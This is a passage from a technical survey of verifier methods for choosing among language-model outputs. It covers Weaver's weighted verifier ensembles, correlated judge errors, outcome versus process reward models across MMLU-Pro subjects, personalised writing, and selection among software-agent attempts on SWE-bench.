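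Here π is the share of candidates that are correct. C is the probability of these votes if the candidate is correct, and W is their probability if it is wrong. With independent errors, each is a product of one probability per verifier. The table uses the three verifiers above, with π = 0.5:

| | Verifier 1 (90%) | Verifier 2 (70%) | Verifier 3 (60%) | C | W | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
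| Candidate A | yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 | 72% |
| Candidate B | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 | 28% |

An equal vote would choose B by two to one. Weaver chooses A, because the most accurate verifier outweighs the other two together.

### Results, and a correction

The four benchmarks are MATH-500, GPQA, and two sets of exam questions drawn from MMLU and MMLU Pro.

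| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one response) | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Average of ten top reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Pass@100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver came within about four points of Pass@100. It also beat a single response from o3-mini, which averaged 86.7.

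The GPQA figure is probably wrong. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Weaver's published code on its published data, using labels for 5% of the questions. They got the same results on the other three benchmarks but 66.4 on GPQA, and they attribute the differences to typos. The original paper also reports 66.4 in one of its smaller experiments. With this figure, Weaver's average falls to 86.2, slightly below o3-mini's.

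Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so lucky guesses inflate Pass@100. The effect is clearest for a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 28.3% of the GPQA questions correctly with one response, little better than guessing among four options, but its Pass@100 was 95.2%. A selector also gets full credit for choosing the right letter even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

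Some of Weaver's judges, such as Sky-T1, are reasoning models, unlike the generator, so part of the gain may come from judges that could have solved the questions themselves, as in the video experiments in the background section. The main comparison doesn't include the judges' own answers.

The labelled questions come from the test set itself. They make up only 1% of it, so they can't add much to the score directly, but it is unclear how well Weaver works with so few. In one experiment, its average was 84.5 with 1% of the questions labelled and 87.5 with 5%, while another table gives 87.5 for both. With no labels and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the average was 79.0.

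### How much the weights add

Weaver differs from the ten-model average in both its weights and its choice of verifiers. In Lee and colleagues' results, a simple average of all the verifiers scored 83.0, so about 14 of Weaver's 17 extra points came from using a different set of verifiers and only about 3 from weighting them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own figures are similarly close, at 85.3 for the simple average and 87.9 for Weaver.

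The researchers also used labelled data to choose the verifiers, leaving out any reward model that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions. A developer with a new task and no labels couldn't filter reward models this way.

When a few dozen labelled questions are available, logistic regression, an older method that learns the weights directly from labelled examples, may be just as good as Weaver. Lee and colleagues gave it the same 5% of questions as Weaver (25 to 36 per benchmark), with all 100 responses to each marked right or wrong. With the 70B generator, it averaged 87.6 and Weaver 86.2. With the 8B generator, it averaged 67.4 and Weaver 68.7. It did badly with only 1% of the questions, scoring 70.5 on MATH-500 in the original paper, well below majority voting.

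### Adding verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined up to 15 verifiers, adding them in order of accuracy. The ensemble beat the best single verifier by up to 8.5%, though the gains shrank with each addition. Combining different models helped much more than using one model repeatedly. On GPQA, the best reward model scored 58.4 when used once and 55.3 when the team averaged its scores over five different prompts. The five most accurate reward models together scored 64.1.

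*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), an earlier system, also scaled up the number of verifiers but gave them equal votes. It prompts language models to each check one aspect of a response and answer true or false, then selects the candidate with the most approvals. With 16 candidates, adding verifiers eventually made this method better than both a reward model and majority voting. Weak verifiers could also improve the output of a stronger generator.

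In the Weaver paper's comparison, the same method averaged 71.6, slightly below majority voting. However, that version used Llama 3.3 70B for every check, while the original used two Gemini models. Llama was also the generator, so its checks probably missed many of its own mistakes.

### Distilling the ensemble

Running 33 verifiers on 100 candidates takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver. Given a question and a response, it learns to predict Weaver's estimated probability that the response is correct. Training doesn't require the true answers, but it does require running the full ensemble on the training questions first.

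The number of training questions matters a lot. These averages over the four benchmarks come from separate small models for each one:

| Share of questions used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4 |
| 20% | 75.3 |
| 50% | 81.5 |
| 80% | 86.0 |
| Full Weaver ensemble | 87.9 |

When trained on 5% of the questions, the small model did no better than a single response. The paper's claim that distillation keeps 98% of Weaver's accuracy depends on running the ensemble on 80% of the questions and testing on the remaining 20%, so a developer would save money only if many more questions of the same kind followed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the small model as specific to its task, and these results are no evidence that it would work on another.

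The paper's figures for how much compute distillation saves conflict. It says that evaluating 100 candidates takes 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full ensemble and 1.01 with the small model (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which is a saving of 97.1%, but it gives the saving as 99.97%. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Weaver*, a summary of the work, apply the higher figure only to verification. The figures would nearly agree if 35.35 and 1.01 both included generating the candidates. The paper says that the small model adds 0.57% to the compute used for generation, so nearly all of the 1.01 would be generation. On that reading, the full ensemble takes about 34 times as much compute as generating the candidates, and distillation removes almost all of the compute needed for verification.

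### Errors that different models share

The formula treats the verifiers' votes as independent given whether the candidate is correct. If verifiers make the same mistakes, the formula counts the same evidence several times. Suppose three verifiers are copies of one model with 70% accuracy. They accept a candidate, and a separate verifier with 90% accuracy rejects it. With π = 0.5, the formula gives a 59% chance that the candidate is correct. Counting the three copies as one vote gives the correct figure, 21%.

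*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that this error can be extreme. In its example, a method that assumes the judges are independent gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses each judge's true accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation between verifiers' scores of only 0.02 to 0.04, which they take as a sign of diversity. However, if half of the candidates are correct, two verifiers with 70% accuracy and independent errors should have a correlation of 0.16, because both are often right. A much lower average suggests that many verifiers are close to chance or that positive and negative correlations cancel out. Lee and colleagues looked at correct and wrong candidates separately and found large positive and negative correlations among the reward models in Weaver's data.

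Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key.

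Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for ensembles because the verifiers a developer would most like to combine may be the least independent. Kim and colleagues also show that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrates models that are less accurate than it is.

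The last section's formula for averaging correlated errors implies that n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies this to 21 combinations of model and prompt that check product labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same family.

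*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds much the same for nine judges on three datasets that test whether one statement follows from another. The nine were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and the first five provided most of that. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than every judge in it, but the panel of nine beat its best judge by only 0.2 points on one dataset and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two. Still, a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best, and a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad one.

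### Mixed, harder and unfamiliar questions

Weaver fits one set of weights to a whole benchmark. This works poorly when the questions vary, because a verifier good at maths may be bad at science. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of five question sets and labelled 5% of the total, choosing those questions either from all five sets or only from GPQA. Their own method, FUSE, uses no labels.

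| Labels from | Generator | Weaver | Simple average | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 8B | 60.1 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| All five sets | 70B | 78.3 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| GPQA only | 8B | 58.4 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| GPQA only | 70B | 79.6 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

Weaver did worse than a simple average in every case, and with the 8B generator, the gap doubled when all the labels came from GPQA. So weights that help on one kind of question can hurt performance on a mixture.

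Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the known answers to group questions by difficulty, then fitted separate weights to each group. With the small models, the best combination of groups and thresholds raised the average from 70.0 to 74.8. With the large models, splitting each benchmark into five groups lowered the average from 85.8 to 79.3.

Lee and colleagues also tested Weaver on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 responses to each, and seven models, including GPT-5.2, scored them. The test included only questions with at least one correct response, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. Choosing a response at random was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% for Weaver, 51.4% for the simple average and 54.3% for FUSE. The four strongest open and closed verifiers in one group, among them GPT-5.2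 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had positively correlated errors, so even this varied panel offered little independent evidence.

On 123 olympiad problems, nine verifiers had similar accuracy and nearly independent errors. Equal weights are close to ideal in those conditions, and the simple average scored 63.8, compared with 62.1 for Weaver.

Weaver did better in a very different setting. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used it to check whether room plans and posters matched a description. For each of 26 tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs that tested features such as whether the chairs faced a table. A user labelled about ten layouts, and Weaver combined the programs' votes. The researchers measured F1, which is high only if a verifier finds most of the good layouts and accepts few bad ones:

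| Verifiers | Task | Weaver | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Rooms | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Programs | Posters | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Prompted judges | Rooms | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Prompted judges | Posters | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Weaver was the best of four ways to combine the programs on 18 tasks. But with four language models as judges, it did much worse than an equal vote on rooms. Language models are poor at spatial reasoning, so some judges may not have met Weaver's assumption that verifiers are better than chance. Four judges also provide few patterns of agreement to learn from. Even with the programs, Weaver's rule for dropping bad verifiers was not enough, so Zhang and colleagues had to test each program on the labelled layouts and remove those that did badly.

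### Later ways to combine verifiers

FUSE tries to make the independence assumption closer to true by searching, for each question, for thresholds at which the verifiers' votes behave most like independent votes. It can measure this without labels because independence implies a fixed relationship between how pairs and triples of verifiers vote. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy, gives every candidate a provisional probability of being correct, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those probabilities. On Weaver's four benchmarks, FUSE averaged 86.3 with the 70B generator and 69.8 with the 8B generator, about the same as Weaver or slightly better. FUSE can set new weights for every question, so it doesn't need to carry weights over from one subject to another, but every verifier must still score every candidate.

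Other methods model the shared errors directly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and common biases, such as a preference for long answers, and estimates the two separately without labels. It reports up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining judges across 12 benchmarks. The Ising-model paper estimates how strongly judges influence or duplicate each other's votes, and gives less weight to agreement between judges that usually agree.

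It is still unclear when weighting is worthwhile. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) found that averaging several judges beat using one, and that weights estimated without labels improved the average further. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which relies on agreement between independently trained models, found no benefit from weighting them by measured accuracy. Weighting changed the results by at most 1.1 points, and lowered the GPQA result from 35.9 to 34.8.

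A developer can also choose one reward model for each prompt instead of combining scores. In *RLAR* (2026), GPT-5.1 picked the reward model, and the system scored 90.4 on part of RewardBench 2, compared with 87.2 for the best existing result listed. Picking reward models at random gave 78.4, and a perfect choice for every prompt would have given 93.5. The largest gains were in maths and instruction following, but they amount to only about four maths prompts and two instruction prompts, because the test had only about 35 and 21 of these, judging from the percentages.

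## Four kinds of verifier tested across fourteen subjects

Weaver combines existing verifiers, but a developer may instead want to train a single verifier for many subjects. That verifier can be an outcome model, which scores whole solutions, or a process model, which scores each step, and either kind can be scalar or generative. Lee and colleagues (not the group that developed FUSE) trained all four combinations under one protocol and compared them in maths and in the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which include law, history, health and engineering. Earlier comparisons came almost entirely from maths, where scoring each step had looked clearly better.

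### Why step scoring became popular

An outcome model is trained on one label per solution. If a ten-step solution is labeled wrong, the model has to infer where the mistake is. A process model is trained on step labels, which give the location directly.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made the main case for step labels. Annotators read a GPT-4-based generator's solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. The team mostly showed them solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because each of these contained at least one mistake the model had missed. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

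The process model trained on these labels chose among 1,860 candidates per problem and got 78.2% right on 500 held-out problems, which later became MATH-500. It beat majority voting and an outcome model at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as candidates were added. The team also tried recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 candidates per problem:

| Exam | Problems | Majority voting | Outcome model | Process model |
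|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome model did worse than voting on all three AP exams, which American high-school students take.

The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment, the large process model labelled one set of solutions in both ways, and training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how far their results would hold outside maths.

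### Where step labels come from

Outcome labels need only an answer key. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes sampling solutions and comparing each final answer with the known one. Step labels are harder to get, and human annotators are the most expensive source of them.

Sampled continuations are a cheaper source of step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to a system called Math-Shepherd. The method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and checks whether the completions reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The method needs many model calls per solution, and it mislabels a wrong step when the model recovers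 from the mistake.

The third source is a language model that reads the solution and identifies the first bad step. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label solutions in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled them with the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps in its prompt. The team checked 90 of the solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the labels that called a solution fully correct and 70% of those that found a mistake. They estimate that about 75% of all the solutions have correct labels, compared with around 80% for the human-labelled PRM800K, so human labels may not be much more accurate. Without the answer and the definitions in the prompt, agreement on the solutions originally labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%.

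Newer methods are meant to work without annotators or judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions step verifiers trained using formal verification tools, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels alone.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single number per candidate, so a scalar process model has to combine its step scores. The choice of rule can change the winner. Suppose solution A has four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95, and solution B has ten steps that all score 0.9:

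| Rule | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| Product | **0.43** | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.84 | **0.90** |
| Last step | **0.95** | 0.90 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises long solutions even when no single step looks bad. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step.

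In practice, the rule for combining step scores matters little. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Averaged over the five generators that Lee and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, the minimum scored 65.4%, the product 65.2%, the last step 64.5% and the average 64.1%. Lee and colleagues used the minimum in their main experiments.

### The reversal outside maths

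Lee and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the earlier findings in maths. They trained the four kinds of model on PRM800K, using base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and had them choose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Among the scalar models, the process model beat the outcome model, and the smaller outcome model did worse than majority voting. Both generative models beat the scalar ones. The generative outcome model was slightly ahead of the generative process model, so even in maths, scoring steps helped only the scalar models.

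For the 14 subjects, the team used Zeng and colleagues' solutions and labels and a base model with 14 billion parameters. They trained the generative models on filtered evaluations by QwQ-32B, using the method described in the section on critiques, and averaged ten evaluations per candidate at test time. These are the accuracies on 2,063 test questions with 16 candidates each:

| Generator | One response | Majority voting | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process | Pass@16 |
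|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

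Among scalar models, scoring each step no longer gives an advantage. The generative outcome model beats the next best verifier by 2 to 5 points with every generator. The same pattern held with two other 8-billion-parameter base models.

With 16 candidates, the generative process model matches the scalar models on average and beats both of them with two of the five generators, so Lee and colleagues' description of it as "not competitive" seems too harsh. It falls behind when there are few candidates. With two candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 55.1%, compared with 56.9% for the scalar process model and 57.3% for the scalar outcome model.

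The generative models had an advantage over the scalar ones because they learned from QwQ-32B's written reasoning as well as from the labels. They could also work out the answers themselves while evaluating, as some judges seem to do. The two generative models share a base model and a teacher, so neither point explains the gap between them. However, the outcome version trained on about 172,000 evaluations and the process version on only 94,000, because fewer process evaluations passed the filter.

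### Transfer between subjects

Process reward models trained only on maths help little in subjects far from it. Zeng and colleagues used scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the best open ones, to weight a majority vote over 16 solutions per MMLU-Pro question. Compared with plain voting, this added 4.8 points in maths, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but less than 0.4 in law, history and philosophy. When the maths models were used to pick the single best candidate instead, they did not beat voting even in subjects close to maths.

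Training on all the subjects fixed much of this. In law, Zeng and colleagues' own process model, VersaPRM, beat voting by 7.9 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM beat it by 1.3. To check that the improvement came from the variety of subjects and not from familiarity with MMLU-Pro's format, they trained one model on the maths part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The model trained on the mixture did better outside maths and slightly better in maths.

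A maths verifier further trained on all 14 subjects did better in maths than a verifier trained on them from an ordinary language model, and about as well in the other subjects. However, a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in maths, benefited less from the mixed data. Zeng and colleagues think it lacked the general knowledge to judge the other subjects.

Lee and colleagues also trained separate verifiers on each subject. Both scalar models did much worse than their multi-subject versions, with a slightly larger drop for the outcome model. The generative models did only slightly worse, and sometimes better. Training on one subject reduces the amount of data as well as its variety, since no subject has more than 500 training questions and history has only 81. The results therefore support the claim that generative verifiers need less data more strongly than the claim that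 they transfer better.

The team then tested the multi-subject verifiers on three new question sets, with 16 candidates per question. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the generative outcome model was again the best. On MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), both generative models clearly beat the scalar ones. The outcome version led on solutions from SmolLM3-3B and roughly tied with the process version on those from Gemma-2-9B. MMLU-Pro includes subjects related to all of these, so the results show how well the verifiers generalize to new exams more than to new fields.

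The MedQA and LEXam results cover only those two generators. Lee and colleagues left out the other three because they did badly even compared with random guessing. That is surprising for a model as strong as Llama-3.1-70B, and may mean there was a problem with the prompts or with how answers were extracted.

### Long solutions and recovered mistakes

One explanation for the reversal is that a process model has more chances to make an error on a long solution. If it classifies each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it classifies every step correctly in 77% of 5-step solutions (0.95⁵) but only 21% of 30-step ones (0.95³⁰). When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, wrongly marking one step as an error is enough to give a correct solution a low score.

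Lee and colleagues also give a proof for models that multiply step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add up. They show that the expected squared error of a solution's log score is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × T,

where T is the number of steps, σ² is the average variance of the error per step, k is the number of neighbouring steps whose errors can be related, and ρ limits how far two such errors can cancel out. With made-up values of σ² = 0.05, k = 2 and ρ = 0.005, the bound is 0.03 per step, or 0.15 for 5 steps and 0.9 for 30.

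For outcome models, the paper derives an upper limit that does not depend on length. But this follows almost directly from the assumption that an outcome model's error variance has such a limit, so the proof doesn't explain why the variance would be limited. The proof also applies to products, whereas the main experiments used the minimum.

The measurements partly support the explanation. When the team grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by length, both process models became much less accurate on long solutions, relative to the outcome models. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model's gain over voting correlated at −0.61 with the average number of steps. The correlation was only −0.06 for the scalar process model, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the outcome models. With 14 subjects, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.53 to be unlikely to occur by chance, and only the first reaches that.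 Most of the solutions are also fairly short. Zeng and colleagues' training set has an average of 5.8 labelled steps per solution, not counting any after the first mistake.

Process models also do badly when a solution recovers from a mistake. Their training labels stop at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. But reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of the cases contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. The process models often rejected these solutions, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. The outcome models did better and improved with size.

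The outcome models might have succeeded by memorising the answers to well-known problems. To test this, the team kept each solution's final step but replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the outcome models relied on the reasoning. Their success is still a little surprising, because the maths version was trained on outcome labels derived from PRM800K's step labels and so learned to treat a solution with any wrong step as incorrect.

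Some of these solutions reach the right answer by luck rather than through a true recovery. Scoring best-of-N on final answers gives lucky solutions and true recoveries equal credit, which favours outcome models. Someone who will rely on the reasoning, as a lawyer might, could reasonably prefer a verifier that rejects lucky solutions.

### Noisy labels and a filter that removes long examples

The step labels in the 14 subjects come from a language model and are often wrong. To test the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues randomly reversed some of PRM800K's step labels. The scalar process model's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative process model's fell much less. When they relabelled about 60% of the MMLU-Pro steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scalar process model improved from 65.6% to 66.6%, about a point above the scalar outcome model. Better labels might therefore restore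 a small advantage for step scoring.

The team blames the generative process model's poor results on the way its training data was filtered. An evaluation stays in the data only if its verdicts match the labels at every step up to the first mistake. This is less likely for longer solutions, just as a checker that is 95% accurate on each step rarely gets all 30 steps right. Only 28% of the evaluations passed, compared with 51% for the outcome model, whose evaluations have to match only one label. In engineering, the figures were 13.5% and 37%.

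As a result, the generative process model trained mostly on short solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, here roughly the average number of steps by which solution lengths would have to change to match those in the test set. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the outcome version and 3.1 for the process version (12.7 in engineering). The generative process model brought smaller gains in subjects with a larger shift (a correlation of −0.63). In maths, where it had worked well, filtering brought the lengths closer to those in the test set.

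However, loosening the filter raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still five points below the generative outcome model. The looser filter let 45.5% of the evaluations through and cut the distance from 3.1 to 2.0. Either the remaining shift causes most of the accuracy loss or the filter is not the main cause.

### Running time and limits of the comparison

The generative models are far slower than the scalar models. On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, both scalar models took 0.0005 seconds to score each solution, while the generative outcome model took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long. The generative process model was faster than the outcome model, at 0.0306 seconds, because it stops at the first mistake it finds. At these rates, scoring 16 candidates takes 0.008 seconds with a scalar model and 0.9 seconds with the generative outcome model.

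Slower scoring can still make sense when generating candidates takes a lot of computing. With candidates from Llama-3.1-70B, the generative outcome model got 73.9% right choosing among 4, while the scalar models reached at most 72.6% with 16. If computing per token is proportional to model size, evaluating each of the 4 candidates ten times with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about as much computing as generating the 12 extra candidates when an evaluation is 1.5 times as long as a solution. With shorter evaluations, the generative verifier would be more accurate and use less computing.

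Lee and colleagues tested verifiers with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA adapters, which add a small set of new weights and leave the original ones fixed. They didn't use reinforcement learning because, they said, it was uncommon for verifiers, but DeepSeek-GRM and several other critic models from 2025 relied on it. The verifiers couldn't run code or look anything up. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the results provide little evidence about open-ended work.

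### Whether step scoring still pays in maths

Step labels remain useful in two newer process models. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, ThinkPRM, and Lee and colleagues copied its design for their generative process model. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 evaluations whose verdicts matched PRM800K's labels, using about 8,000 step labels. It matched or beat a scalar process model with the same base model, trained on all 712,000 labels, on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME 2024.

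ThinkPRM also transferred better, although it was trained only on maths. It beat the scalar process model by 8 points (about seven questions) on 86 physics questions from GPQA and by 4.5 points (about nine problems) on 200 programming problems. On the physics questions, the scalar model got much worse with 32 candidates. The comparison doesn't include a generative outcome model, so it supports written evaluations more than step scoring.

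In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues trained one verifier on 65,000 evaluations that matched every step label and another on 128,000 that matched only the final outcome. The first performed much better with beam search, which builds solutions one step at a time and keeps only the most promising partial ones, so it particularly rewards good judgement of individual steps. They also found that once ThinkPRM has labelled a step wrong, it is more likely to label later steps wrong too, which would make it miss cases where a solution recovers from an earlier mistake.

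Gan and colleagues designed a scalar process model that allows for recovery. For each step, it predicts a "break" probability α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability β, that the step fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new probability is

p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the next step contains a clear mistake, with α = 0.8 and β = 0. The probability falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the following step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, the probability rises to 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.75. The minimum rule would have kept the solution's score at 0.18. The score after the last step is the score of the whole solution, so the model can learn from outcome labels as well as step labels.

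Gan and colleagues trained versions with each kind of label and tested them on three tasks in maths:

| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | Finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

The best-of-N figures are averages over six generators and between 8 and 128 candidates per problem. Step labels added 0.2 points in best-of-N selection, 2.7 in beam search and almost 10 in finding the first mistake. So outcome labels, which are easier to collect, worked nearly as well as step labels for choosing among finished solutions.

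An ordinary scalar process model trained only on step labels averaged 69.1% in best-of-N, compared with 73.9% for a model trained on outcomes. Its worst result was 46.0%, with a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This was below the 51.6% for a single response and the 62.4% for the outcome-trained model, which fits the idea that step scoring fails on reasoning that revises itself. However, the step-trained model had seen only a fifth of PRM800K, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, averaged 74.1%. With enough labels, step scoring can apparently keep up with outcome scoring in maths, but it no longer has the large lead that Lightman and colleagues found.

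Step labels may still be more useful for training a generator. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with step rewards solved 63.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 53.8% for one trained with outcome rewards.

### Personalised writing

All of these tests have right answers. General reward models transfer even less well when the task is to write as a particular person would. *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, from September 2026, tested four of them, including the Skywork V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The nine datasets covered short texts such as headlines and tweets, long answers to personal questions, and explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 64 candidates per prompt. The reward models judged these candidates using the same information about the user that the generator had.

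The four verifiers' choices mostly stayed flat or got worse as candidates were added. On short texts, even the best verifier stopped improving by 16 candidates. On long answers, its choices were never better than a single response, and it improved slowly only on the explanations. With 64 candidates, it achieved at most 23% of the possible gain on any dataset and less than 12% on eight of the nine.

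The problem seems to be the reward models' training data rather than their size or design. The ranking model that beat all four (see the section on RewardBench 2) has only 2.8 million parameters. It takes the generator's hidden states as input and was trained on candidates for the same kind of task. Fine-tuning the Skywork model on the same candidates worked even better. A 30-million-parameter version of the ranking model achieved between 45% and 94% of the fine-tuned model's gain, depending on the dataset. Both approaches need examples of what each dataset's users wrote, and the fine-tuned model needs a separate copy for every dataset.

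The researchers measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how much a candidate's wording overlaps with the text the user actually wrote. They also tried BLEU, which also measures word overlap, and the small network again made the best choices on all nine datasets. But the same candidate out of 64 scored highest on both measures for only 12% to 37% of prompts. Much of the possible gain may therefore be chance overlap that no selector could predict, just as lucky guesses inflate Pass@K on multiple-choice questions. No human readers judged whether the chosen texts sounded more like the user.

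## SWE-RM: choosing among software agents' attempts

Most of the solutions in the last section were a few steps long. A software agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a code repository, may take a hundred steps to fix one reported bug. Each candidate is a complete attempt, with a log of everything the agent wrote, ran and got back, and a patch of its final code changes. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read the whole log and the patch and estimate whether the attempt fixed the bug. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models that generated many of the attempts.

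### Running tests, scoring, or both

A selector judging code can also run it. Nearly all of this work relies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues. The benchmark counts an issue as resolved only if the patched code passes two groups of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The regression tests check that everything else still works.

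A selector normally has no access to the hidden tests, so it must rely on weaker ones. The repository's own tests can show that a patch broke something, but they usually passed while the bug was there, so they can't show that the bug is fixed. A language model can write new tests for the bug, but these may be wrong. Tests also can't rank two patches that pass equally many.

A reward model gives a graded score and needs no working copy of the software, but it can miss errors that running the code would reveal. R2E-Gym and DeepSWE, two open projects from 2025 that trained both agents and verifiers, therefore use both methods. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe their procedure:

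1. A reward model scores every attempt, and the system keeps the better half.
2. The system runs the repository's existing tests on the remaining patches.
3. It runs further tests that a language model has written for the issue.
4. Among the attempts that survive, it returns the one with the highest score from the reward model.

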